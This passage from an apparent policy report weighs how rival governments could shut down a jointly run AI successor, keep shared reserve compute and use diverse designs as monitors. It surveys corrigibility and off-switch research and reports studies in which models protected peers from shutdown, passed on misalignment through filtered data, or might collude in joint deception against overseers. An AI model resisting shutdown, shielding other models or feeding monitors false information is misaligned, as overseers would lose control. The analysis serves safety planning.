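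Automatic shutdown using "continue" messages would also be safer than having AI systems bomb data centres. If a government cannot decide whether to renew its consent, the successor stops. A false alarm would interrupt some services instead of destroying buildings, and the parties could reverse the shutdown. They might still want to be able to destroy the chips in case the successor disabled the halting circuits. However, Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly target data centres to harm a rival. A data centre built to be easily destroyed would be a tempting target for any enemy of the settlement.

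### Whether the successor would cooperate

All these switches would be more reliable if the successor did not resist being switched off. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. A corrigible AI would let its programmers shut it down or change it, and would not deceive or manipulate them to avoid this. It would also repair a broken shutdown button, or at least report the fault, and make sure any new AI it built was corrigible too.

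Soares and colleagues tried to write down a goal with these properties. Suppose an AI expects to achieve 10 units of its goal if it keeps running and 1 if its programmers press the button. It would give up as much as 9 units to prevent them from doing so. One proposed solution is to add a correction to the value of being shut down:

correction = (expected value if nobody presses the button) − (expected value if somebody does)

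Here the correction is 9, so both outcomes are worth 10 and the AI has no reason to prevent the shutdown or to cause it. But it has no reason to keep the button working either. If maintaining the button used up 0.1 units, the AI would let it fail, and it might build new AIs without one. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements. This gap would matter for a successor that maintained its own data centres and designed its own replacement.

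*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that wants what the human wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. For example, an action might have an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows the action's value and blocks only bad actions, proposing it is worth 8 on average. The robot therefore doesn't disable the switch, because its uncertainty makes the human's decision valuable to it.

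The result weakens if the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 8 − 12e. Acting without waiting is worth 4, so the robot prefers it once e is above one third. In a settlement, a stop order given as a bargaining tactic would count as such a mistake. If the parties blocked every bad action but also half of the good ones for political reasons, waiting would be worth 4, the same as acting. Using the switch as a threat could therefore give even a well-meaning successor a reason to ignore it.

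Later papers found other ways the incentive fails. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Ryan Carey, 2018) showed that it can disappear if programmers misdescribe the range of goals the human might have. The robot may then become confident in a wrong goal and treat an order to stop as uninformative. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. It found that an AI with private information sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even when it shares the human's goals and the human is perfectly rational. A superintelligent successor would have a great deal of private information.

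The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes an AI that has no preference between being shut down early and being shut down late. It would still prefer better results to worse ones among outcomes where it runs for the same length of time, so it could be useful, but it would not sacrifice any of those results to stay on. However, developers would have to train these preferences into a system and then confirm that they were there, and that check would face the same obstacles as any other test of the successor's goals.

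In most of this work, one person or one team holds the switch. With several parties, the successor would also need a rule for whose order counts. If one government ordered it to stop and another ordered it to continue, it would have to disobey one of them. The parties could train it to accept a stop order from either, but this would make the threat of a shutdown more powerful in bargaining, and anyone who stole one government's credentials could shut it down. Above all, the off-switch game assumes that the robot wants to serve people. It gives no reason why a successor with settled goals of its own would obey, so the parties would still need physical switches for the case they fear most, a superior intelligence that might resist.

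### The cost of stopping

The two OpenAI pauses mentioned earlier are small examples of a developer stopping work on powerful systems. OpenAI paused a model that misbehaved during internal use, and it paused projects that did not yet meet a stricter security standard. Both pauses were easy compared with stopping the successor, since OpenAI could reverse them without asking anyone. A company that pauses internal work loses time, but its customers can keep using its existing products.

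Delaying a release also causes the public little disruption. According to Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (2026), the White House told OpenAI in June to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6 while officials approved customers one at a time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. Nobody yet depended on the model. Withdrawing the successor after years of use would be far more disruptive, and how long any pause could last would depend largely on how long essential services could run without AI.

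The parties could lower the cost by stopping the successor in stages. They might first prevent it from training new models, then cut its access to outside tools and networks, and shut down its simpler services last. In the earlier payoff model, suppose a partial stop costs 1 and provides a third of the protection of a full pause, which reduces S from 30 to 10. A partial stop would then be worthwhile if the chance of misalignment were above 9 per cent. The parties started with a 10 per cent risk, so even an inconclusive test would justify a partial stop. But a partial stop would alert a misaligned successor to the parties' suspicions while it was still running.

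The parties could also hold regular drills, switching the successor off for an hour every month. Engineers could then find out which services failed and whether every data centre stopped. Governments would get used to giving the order, and a real pause would cause less alarm in the markets. But a misaligned successor could cooperate with a drill because it expected to be switched back on within the hour, so even many successful drills would not prove that the parties could turn it off permanently.

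## Reserve AI capacity held in common

After the parties switch off the successor, hospitals and power grids will need other AI systems to take over some of its work. A national reserve could do this but, as the payoff model showed, it also improves its owner's chances of defecting. The parties could instead share a reserve that none of them could start alone. Nobody has built one for AI, and the closest working example is a store of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan.

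### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

Most nuclear power stations run on low-enriched uranium (LEU), which usually contains 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235. The plants that produce it can also produce bomb material, so every country that builds one adds to the risk of nuclear weapons spreading. *IAEA LEU Bank*, a 2017 fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the non-profit that first funded the project, describes the bank as a way for countries to secure a fuel supply without building such a plant.

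The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) owns and controls the bank's 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which it keeps at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan. According to Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*, this is typically enough to fill the core of one 1,000-megawatt reactor or refuel it three times. In 2006, Warren Buffett offered $50 million through the Nuclear Threat Initiative if the IAEA raised another $100 million. The United States then committed about $50 million, the European Union up to $32 million, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. Kazakhstan leases the building to the IAEA for one euro a year.

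A country can buy fuel from the bank only if exceptional circumstances have cut off the supply to a power station and the country cannot get fuel from the market, another government or anywhere else. According to the IAEA, the country must also have a full inspection agreement in force, with no sign that it has diverted nuclear material and no open dispute about its inspections. It pays the full cost of restocking the bank. It may use the fuel only in a power reactor and may not enrich it further unless the IAEA agrees. The IAEA's Director General decides whether a request meets these conditions.

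Some supplier states wanted the IAEA to seek their consent before passing on uranium that came from them. The agency's staff objected that a country could not rely on a reserve that its suppliers could block (Rauf, 2015). Nobody has yet tested the arrangement in an emergency. The plant's operator said in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* that no country had asked for the fuel since the bank opened in 2019.

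Russia keeps a similar reserve of 120 tonnes at Angarsk in Siberia. It owns the fuel and pays all the costs, including transport to St Petersburg, where the IAEA takes over each shipment and passes it to the buyer. Anton Khlopkov explains in his chapter of Yudin's *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2011) that the IAEA's Director General can order a delivery without asking Russia or the agency's Board of Governors. The Board has no vote because its members might include the governments that had cut off a country's fuel for political reasons.

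Russia filled the Angarsk reserve within a year of signing the agreement, since it already had the enrichment plants and spent only about $1 million on storage. The bank in Kazakhstan took 13 years from Buffett's offer to the first delivery. But a country that depends on Angarsk also depends on Russia keeping its promise to issue export licences for the fuel.

Neither reserve requires a country to give up enriching uranium. Yudin reports that many countries without enrichment plants saw proposals for shared fuel supplies as an attempt to take away their right to nuclear technology and create a cartel of suppliers. Governments made progress only with voluntary schemes that left this right intact. Parties to a settlement would have to give up much more, since they would dismantle their national AI before relying on the reserve.

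### A backup that someone has used

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault is a better test of whether a stored backup works. Norway opened it in 2008 inside a mountain on an Arctic island, and seed collections around the world send duplicates there for storage at −18 °C. Norway owns the vault, but each depositor still owns its seeds, and nobody else may withdraw them.

ICARDA, an international research centre for farming in dry regions, kept a major collection of wheat, barley, lentils and other crops near Aleppo in Syria. It had sent duplicates of most of the collection to Svalbard before the civil war cut it off from the site. In 2015, ICARDA made the vault's first withdrawal, of about 38,000 samples. Its staff grew them in Lebanon and Morocco to produce fresh seed and began returning new duplicates to Svalbard in 2017.

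ICARDA did not need anyone's permission to withdraw its seeds, and it still had scientists and fields outside Syria, but rebuilding took several years because each sample had to grow and produce seed. An AI reserve would similarly need people and working equipment as well as stored copies. Norway can let each depositor decide alone when to withdraw because the seeds are harmless, but the parties to an AI reserve could not allow this because a withdrawn system might be dangerous.

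### What the reserve would contain

The parties could stock the reserve with models that came before the successor. Engineers would have studied these models for years and would know many of their faults. The models would also be weaker than the successor, and so less useful to a party that stole them. They could still be unsafe, however, because they could share a flaw with the successor.

The weights would be easy to store because they are only files. The chips and their power supply would take far more space and money. The fuel bank fits into a warehouse of 880 square metres, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA fuel bank receives first delivery of uranium*, and needs no power station. If the AI reserve had 100,000 chips that each used 1.5 kilowatts including cooling (both numbers are invented), it would need 150 megawatts, which is 108,000 megawatt-hours over 30 days. Diesel generators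 would burn more than 20,000 tonnes of fuel to generate that much electricity. Power from the public grid would be cheaper, but the reserve couldn't rely on it if the successor were running the grid.

The reserve would also need a permanent staff who could start it without the successor's help. Engineers from every party could work in mixed teams, so no national group could run a site alone. They would have to practise by running the reserve from time to time and letting the other parties watch.

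### Location and guards

A neutral party could host the reserve capacity. In May 2026, Kazakhstan said it was willing to play a similar role by taking Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium if Iran and the United States reached an agreement. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, thought both countries might accept this, as Shorouk News reported in *وكالة الطاقة الذرية*.

Neutrality would not protect an AI reserve from a great power that wanted to seize it. Kazakhstan must guard the IAEA's fuel bank against theft, sabotage and seizure, and staff of the plant that houses it may enter without the agency's permission only in an emergency. Under a similar rule, a government hosting an AI reserve could invent an emergency to get inside, so the parties would need to keep the keys to the weights elsewhere.

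A remote site would also have trouble reaching the people it was meant to help. The first fuel delivery to Kazakhstan took more than four weeks by truck, ship and train. AI services could travel by cable in a fraction of a second, but an opponent could cut the cables. Sites close to the hospitals and grids that needed them would be more reliable, though most would be on the parties' own territory.

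The Acheson–Lilienthal report, prepared by advisers to the US State Department in 1946, addressed a related problem. It recommended that an international authority own the world's uranium, run all the dangerous nuclear plants, and spread its plants and stockpiles among countries. If one country seized those on its territory, the others would have comparable ones on theirs, and the seizure would warn them of the danger. The American diplomat Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations that June, but the Soviet Union rejected it, so nobody has tried distributing plants this way.

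A shared reserve would combine well with a split key. Suppose four parties each host a quarter of the chips, and unlocking the model weights takes any three of them. If one party seized its own site, it would have a quarter of the chips but could not unlock the models, and the other three could still start their sites without its consent. The protection is incomplete, because that party could run other weights it had hidden, and two hosts might act together.

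This arrangement is much weaker with only two parties. If unlocking the weights requires both, a seizure locks out the victim as well as the thief. If either can unlock them alone, both can restart their halves and may resume the race that the settlement was supposed to end. A common reserve therefore works better with at least three parties that do not simply follow the United States or China.

### National cold storage

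The "cold storage" in *AI 2040* takes the opposite approach, since each country keeps its own store of chips, matched to what it had before the deal. Forethought's figures show how this would affect other countries as well as the two rivals:

| Share of compute | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| In all data centres, 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| In cold storage | 80% | 8% | 12% |

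The rest of the world would lose even more ground to the United States than China would. For every 100 units of American compute, its compute would fall from 129 units to 15. Countries that had built up their own AI industries during the deal would probably object to such a store more strongly than China. The store would also not restore the old balance of knowledge, since Forethought expects China to keep the algorithms and probably the chip technology it had gained by then.

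The small size of the stores makes them safer. Total compute in the plan grows about 10,000-fold between 2030 and 2040, so the stores would hold roughly one ten-thousandth of the 2040 total. Forethought reports an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If so, an explosion that relied on cold storage would take about 600 times as long as one that used all the compute in 2040, which would give governments time to negotiate or intervene.

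National stores also avoid the need for a joint decision, since each government can open its own even if it is no longer speaking to the others. This matters because the successor's failure and the collapse of the agreement could easily happen together, with each party accusing the other of sabotage. A common reserve might then stay locked when people needed it most. The parties could reduce this danger by giving each country a small store for hospitals and power grids and holding anything larger in common, though even a small store would make it somewhat easier for a country to defect.

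### Releasing the reserve

To release reactor fuel, the Director General has to establish that a country's supply has failed but does not have to decide who is to blame. The parties could adopt a similar rule and release the AI reserve whenever the successor has been out of service for 48 hours for any reason, so that they would not have to prove misalignment first. But anyone who could stop the successor could then also open the reserve, so the same party should not control both decisions.

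Giving one official the Director General's authority would be riskier with AI, because a mistaken release could start a race. A mistaken fuel delivery only leaves a country with some extra reactor fuel that is still under inspection. Requiring several parties to unlock the weights together would guard against a mistaken release but add some delay.

The fuel bank's rule against helping countries with unresolved inspection disputes would also be hard to copy. A country without reactor fuel can often buy electricity from its neighbours, but a party without the successor might have no other advanced AI to run its hospitals. Excluding it from the reserve would harm its patients, and its rivals could make accusations to get it excluded. The parties could instead guarantee every party a minimum service and deny a suspected defector only the more powerful uses, such as help with research.

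A reserve that stays locked until the successor stops cannot help test it. The parties could keep a small part unlocked for testing under joint control, which would settle who owns the testing model. They would need to separate this part from the rest of the reserve, because text or code from a misaligned successor could mislead or damage the testing model.

The parties may be unable to take a reserve model back after an emergency, because anyone who obtains its weights can copy them in hours. Unlike reactor fuel, the model is not used up. The weights should therefore stay inside the reserve's data centres, and hospitals and other users could send requests to the model there. Each release could end after 30 days unless the parties renewed it with "continue" messages like those described earlier.

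The parties could also forbid further training, much as the IAEA forbids further enrichment. One of Plan A's creators has suggested storing chips with a safer model's weights built into them, so that they could run nothing else. Such chips would be much less useful to a defector, but engineers could not correct a fault in the model without replacing the chips.

### Keeping it usable

Rauf notes that low-enriched uranium, the reactor fuel, does not deteriorate and can be stored safely for many years. The IAEA still has to recertify the 60 steel cylinders that hold it. Donors pledged enough to cover the estimated costs until 2036. Seeds need more care than fuel. They slowly die, so their owners have to test them and grow replacements.

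An AI reserve would become less useful over time even if nothing in it broke. After ten years, hospitals would have new equipment and power companies new control systems that the old models had not been trained on. The chips would also need replacing. If 10 per cent failed each year (another invented number), only about 35 per cent would still work after ten years (0.9¹⁰). Donors could pay for replacements in advance, as they did for the fuel bank, but the factories that made them might depend on the successor.

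Updates would have to come from people who could check them without the successor's help. Engineers could write small programs that connect old models to new hospital systems without changing the models' weights. Training a new model every few years would keep the reserve useful but also make it more attractive to a defector. Engineers might also be tempted to train the new model on the successor's writing, which could pass on the flaw that the reserve was meant to guard against.

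The parties could start the reserve every three months and have it run a few hospitals for a day. This would test whether the power supply, software and staff were ready. The exercise would also show the successor how the reserve worked, unless the parties could keep it out of every system the successor monitored. That seems unlikely if the successor ran most of the economy.

### Where the comparison with fuel fails

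Someone who steals reactor fuel still needs an enrichment plant to make a bomb from it, even though producing low-enriched uranium already takes more than two thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade. A working AI reserve would have no comparable barrier, because a model that can repair hospital software can also look for weaknesses in a rival's networks.

Reserve AI capacity would have more in common with Iran's stock of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent than with reactor fuel. The IAEA fuel bank has no licence to hold such material, and storing it in Kazakhstan would require a separate legal framework and special facilities, according to Al Bayan's *"فاينانشال تايمز": كازاخستان تعرض استلام اليورانيوم الإيراني* (2026). The IAEA's rules for reactor fuel would therefore be too weak a model for guarding AI.

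Acheson and Lilienthal's advisers thought that denaturing nuclear material, by mixing it with other isotopes, would let countries use it without being able to make bombs quickly. Within weeks, a group of scientists from the wartime bomb project cautioned that denaturing could help a system of controls but could not remove the danger by itself. Building chips that run only one model is a similar idea, and a determined party might find a way around that restriction too.

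The fuel bank can also be small because it is the last of several protections. Under a framework the IAEA suggested, countries would first buy fuel on the market, then turn to promises from suppliers and governments, and finally draw on a physical reserve. The market supplies more than 380 reactor refuellings a year, while the bank holds enough for three. Parties sharing an AI reserve would have no such market to try first, and they would all need help on the same day. They would have to agree beforehand whose hospitals, grids and water systems the reserve would serve first.

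The greatest difference from a fuel shortage is that a misaligned successor might deliberately work against the reserve. It could know where the sites were from reading the settlement. It might alter the stored weights, supply faulty parts or cause a minor emergency to make the parties open the reserve too early. The parties could keep the reserve off all networks and have each government record a fingerprint of the weights, a short number computed from the file that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. Matching fingerprints would show that nobody had changed the weights since the parties stored them, but would give no assurance about the power supply, the chips or the staff.

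### A reserve that is weak enough and strong enough

The reserve must be large enough to keep essential services running but too small for a party that seized it to build a superior AI before the others could respond. The AI Futures Project's estimate gives a rough way to compare these limits. Let T be the time in which a party could build such an AI with all the successor's compute, and let s be the reserve's size as a share of that compute. With the reserve alone, the party would need

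time = T × 5^(−log₁₀ s)

Suppose T is 4 days, another invented number. A thief would then get what it wanted in 20 days with a reserve one tenth the size of the successor's compute, and in 100 days with one a hundredth the size. If the other parties needed 60 days to stop the thief, the largest safe reserve would be about 2 per cent. If essential services needed 1 per cent, the parties could choose any size between 1 and 2 per cent. But if stopping the thief took 200 days, the limit would be about 0.4 per cent, which is less than essential services need, so no single reserve would be both safe and useful.

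The reserve could be larger if it were spread over several countries. If four parties each hosted a quarter of it and could seize only that quarter, the limit would apply to each site separately. Even with a response time of 200 days, the four sites could together hold about 1.5 per cent, which would be enough for essential services.

The formula depends on a speculative estimate for AIs that can do AI research. A party that seized an older model without this ability might need far longer, so the parties could safely store more compute with such a model. But a party with secret chips or better algorithms would need less time than the formula gives.

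A reserve of 1 or 2 per cent running older models would probably not defeat a successor that was still running. It would be most useful after the successor was shut down, when it could keep hospitals open and help engineers work through the evidence. This could make governments more willing to order a shutdown. In the earlier payoff model, suppose the reserve raised the value of life after a successful fallback from 60 to 75, and the fallback still worked half the time. Stopping a sound successor would then lose 25 and stopping a misaligned one would gain 37.5 on average, so the probability of misalignment needed to justify a full stop would fall from 57 to 40 per cent.

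## Using different designs to avoid a shared flaw

A reserve gives the parties something to run after a shutdown, but its models could have the same flaw as the successor. If engineers trained both with similar methods and data, whatever made the successor misaligned may have affected the reserve models too. The parties could guard against this by building a second AI on different principles. How much this helps depends on how different the two systems really are and what the parties use the second one for.

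### Three uses for a second design

The parties could run the second AI as a monitor that reads the successor's plans and code and warns inspectors about anything suspicious. This would restore some of the independent testing they lose by dismantling their own systems, and it could expose flaws that people cannot see. But a monitor that could follow the successor's work would have to be fairly capable, so a party that gained control of it would have a start on a national AI. If one country's engineers had designed most of the monitor, the other country would wonder which faults it might overlook.

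Alternatively, the parties could run several successors and allow important actions only when all of them agree. A misaligned system could then do little alone, even if nobody had noticed the problem. However, each government might see one of the successors as its own, particularly if its laboratories designed it, and the governments would then compete over upgrades and shares of the chips. Each system could also block the others, as NATO and the UN could block each other's decisions in Bosnia.

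The parties could also leave the second design unused until the successor fails. This would save them from having to rebuild with the method that had just failed, though the spare could not warn anyone or block anything while unused. The parties would compete over who could start it first. Joint keys like those for a common reserve would help, but the engineers who developed the spare would still know how to build another at home.

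### How shared causes limit the benefit

In the report's first invented example, two national AIs each had an independent 10 per cent chance of being misaligned, so the chance that both were misaligned was 1 per cent. Now suppose that 30 per cent of the risk (also an invented figure) comes from causes that would affect both, such as a mistaken theory of training that both teams believe. There is then a 3 per cent chance that a shared cause spoils both systems, and each has a further 7 per cent risk of its own:

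P(both misaligned) ≈ 0.03 + 0.07² ≈ 0.035

The table repeats the calculation for other shares and for three systems.

| Share of the risk with a common cause | Both of two misaligned | All of three misaligned | At least one of two misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 16.5% |
| 60% | 6.2% | 6.0% | 13.8% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If the systems' failures have independent causes, adding a third system makes it ten times less likely that all of them fail. If 30 per cent of the risk is shared, a third system barely helps, and the parties would do better to look for the shared causes.

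If the successor is misaligned, the chance that the spare is misaligned too is about 35 per cent (0.035 / 0.10), up from the parties' initial 10 per cent. If two successors have to agree, the chance that at least one is misaligned is 16.5 per cent, and that one can hold up useful work or demand something for its consent.

Nobody knows what share of the risk would be common to two advanced AIs. Researchers have measured something similar in ordinary software.

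### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases and compared its output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

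Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. The published statistics imply that independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one version, and the shared ones turned up at both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working separately go wrong in the same places. They did not blame the specification for these mistakes. They also warned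 that the result might not hold for other programs, and said it did not make N-version programming useless. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. Five coding tools and 23 models produced 48 versions that passed the entry tests. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Versions from different tools and in different programming languages often failed on exactly the same cases. The most common mistake was to draw the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

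Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for groups of three. But one version, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for more than half of the original average, so much of the gain came from outvoting it. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times. Voting therefore worked well against errors unique to one version but poorly against errors that many versions shared.

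Using different models helped only partly in a larger study. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. A vote among five versions raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the versions came from one model, that share was below 30 per cent. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request.

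The parties could not easily measure how independent their two systems were. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence for software that must almost never fail, because the failures are too rare to count. The parties would have no failures to count, since each AI might fail catastrophically only once.

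### The Space Shuttle's fifth computer

Four of the computers on NASA's Space Shuttle ran identical flight software in step. If one broke, the others could carry on, but a programming error could disable all four at once. According to the NASA Office of Logic Design, this risk and the complexity of the main system led NASA to load a fifth computer with backup software that other programmers had developed independently. The backup only had to continue the ascent or bring the vehicle home safely.

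A different company wrote the Space Shuttle's backup flight software, according to a NASA description quoted by the computer scientist Chris Johnson. During flight, the backup tracked the state of the main system so that the crew could hand over control by pressing a button. The National Academies' *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) reports that no crew had needed to use it. NASA had by then kept a second design ready for 15 years, but the flights gave no evidence of how well it would have coped with a real failure.

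The second design also caused trouble. On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the scheduled first launch, the crew and technicians could not start the backup alongside the main software. Jack Garman of NASA's Johnson Space Center wrote, in an article excerpted by the NASA Office of Logic Design, that there had been no way to start the backup properly that day. The fault delayed the flight, even though the main software could have flown the vehicle.

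The parties could copy the Shuttle's narrow backup by building a small, simple system that only kept power and water running. It would be easier to check than a second superintelligence and less useful to a defector. But a Shuttle crew could hope to see from the vehicle's behaviour that the main software had failed, whereas a misaligned successor might perform perfectly until it was too late to switch to the backup. The Shuttle's backup also relied on information from the main system to follow it. A misaligned successor might deliberately give its monitor false information, which flight software would not do.

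### Whether AI models share their errors

AI models from different companies can make the same mistakes, which limits how well they can check each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with one third if they had guessed at random. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, but also between accurate models from different companies. Models may therefore become less useful for catching each other's mistakes as developers improve them.

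*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how much a group of models is worth. If N models vote and the average correlation between their errors is ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), the group is worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models as judges, meaning models that grade other systems' answers. Their average correlation of 0.39 made them worth about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one.

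Choosing another company's model may add no independence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges and found that the errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, against 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Pairing leading judges with open-weight ones, which were less accurate on that test, lowered the correlation to 0.07. By the formula, two judges count as 1.4 independent votes at a correlation of 0.42 and nearly 1.9 at 0.07. The parties might therefore learn more from a less capable monitor with a different design than from a near-copy of the successor. But that monitor would make more mistakes of its own, and the study found that the most independent group of judges did not always vote most accurately.

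AI models make more similar forecasting errors than people do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The parties also cannot rely on a model's family to predict how independent its errors will be. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different small models, and models from the same family were not measurably more alike than models from different families.

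These studies all measure wrong answers rather than misaligned goals, and two models can make the same mistake about geometry while having different goals. But the likely reasons for their shared mistakes, such as similar training data and methods, could also give them similar goals, so it would be unwise to assume that their goals are independent.

### Traits passed through unrelated data

Engineers could save a lot of work by training the second AI on text written by the successor. They might filter out anything suspicious first, but that may not be enough. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025) in which a "teacher" model told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the numbers had nothing to do with animals.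 Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning and also found it with computer code and written reasoning.

The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student started as the same model. Blank and colleagues suggest that the instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which leaves slight traces in whatever the teacher writes. In their account, a student with the same internal layout can best imitate the text by shifting in the same direction, which also makes it like owls. In a model with a different layout, the traces do not correspond to a love of owls.

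*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that traits related to the teacher's also transfer to the student, and that the student often gains more of a related trait than of the teacher's own. Engineers who tested the second AI only for the successor's known fault could therefore miss a related one.

The danger may be smaller than these results suggest. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues found the effect only with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model. The effect disappeared when they retrained the whole model, and usually also when they tested the student with different opening instructions from those used in training. They call it an unstable way of passing on behaviour. But they tested harmless preferences in small open models. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, whose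 retraining method OpenAI does not disclose, and showed that a misaligned teacher could pass on its misalignment through filtered numbers and written reasoning. The parties could avoid most of the risk by starting the second AI from a different base model and keeping the successor's writing out of its training data. If the successor had written much of the world's text by then, they would need older data that they had set aside in advance.

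### One joint design or several separate ones

Designing one successor jointly removes the diversity that separate designs would provide. Engineers from formerly rival laboratories would settle on one training method and one set of tests, and any mistake they agreed on would go into the only system. The studies of today's models suggest that rival laboratories were never very independent, so the parties would lose less diversity than it seems, but they would still lose the chance that one country had tried something different.

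Supporters of a joint design can reply that two teams examining one system will find flaws that either would miss alone. Suppose each team misses 20 per cent of serious flaws (another invented figure). If their misses were independent, only 4 per cent of the flaws would escape both teams. If half of each team's misses came from shared blind spots, about 11 per cent would escape (0.10 + 0.10²). That is still far fewer than the 20 per cent that would remain in each system if each team reviewed a separate one. Separate reviews would not catch the 11 per cent either, since both teams miss those flaws.

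This reply is persuasive for flaws that a careful reviewer could find. It is weaker for a flaw that no review can detect and that comes from the training method, because a different method might not have it. Close cooperation could also create new blind spots, as one team's confidence weakens the other's doubts. However, Knight and Leveson found shared faults even though they kept their programmers apart. The parties could at least have each national team write its own review of the design before comparing notes.

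A single good model can also be more accurate than a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5 per cent of the questions correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 was correct on 84.3 per cent. Models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so correct answers were often outvoted. This favours using a second design as a monitor whose objections people investigate, instead of giving it a vote. Relying on one good design also has a limit, because the researchers needed an answer key to identify the best model, and the parties would have no answer key for the successor's goals.

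### Whether misaligned systems would check each other

A second AI could be misaligned in a different way from the successor. It might then treat the successor as a rival and expose it, or the two might make a deal. No experiment has tested bargaining between advanced misaligned AIs, but there is some evidence on whether today's models favour one another.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) compared how judges from different families of open models rated the same answers, and found that judges in every family favored models from their own. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), an older model that handles images and text favored its own successors, which is a reason to be cautious about using an ancestor of the successor AI to monitor it. The bias is not universal, however. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored its relative GPT-5.5 at 52.6 per cent, between the 51.2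 and 55.2 per cent given by judges from two other families.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports a more worrying result. It tested eight models from several American and Chinese developers, and all of them sometimes disobeyed instructions in order to protect another model from being shut down. Nobody had told them to do this, and they knew only about their past dealings with the other model. They protected cooperative models more, in up to 99 per cent of cases, but also protected some that they recognised as uncooperative. The researchers told Fortune that the models may be copying human patterns, avoiding harm to others, or showing "something resembling AI solidarity". None of these explanations requires the models to make a bargain, but a monitor that behaved this way would be unreliable when its warning could lead to a shutdown.

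More capable systems might protect each other for strategic reasons. Suppose two misaligned AIs each value full control at 100 and half control at 50, and a joint deception would succeed 80 per cent of the time. Each expects 40 from cooperating. If one exposes the other, and people keep trusting the informer with probability r, the informer may later take full control, so it expects up to 100r. With these invented numbers, informing is the better choice only if r is above 0.4.

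The rivalry would then protect people from one of the AIs and leave them depending on the other. The parties could switch off both systems after any report, which would be reasonable if their faults often had a common cause. But that would make r zero, and neither AI would have a reason to report anything. The parties could instead promise the informer something it values at more than 40, such as a protected share of computing power for harmless purposes. This would work only if the informer believed that people would keep a promise to a machine they thought was misaligned.

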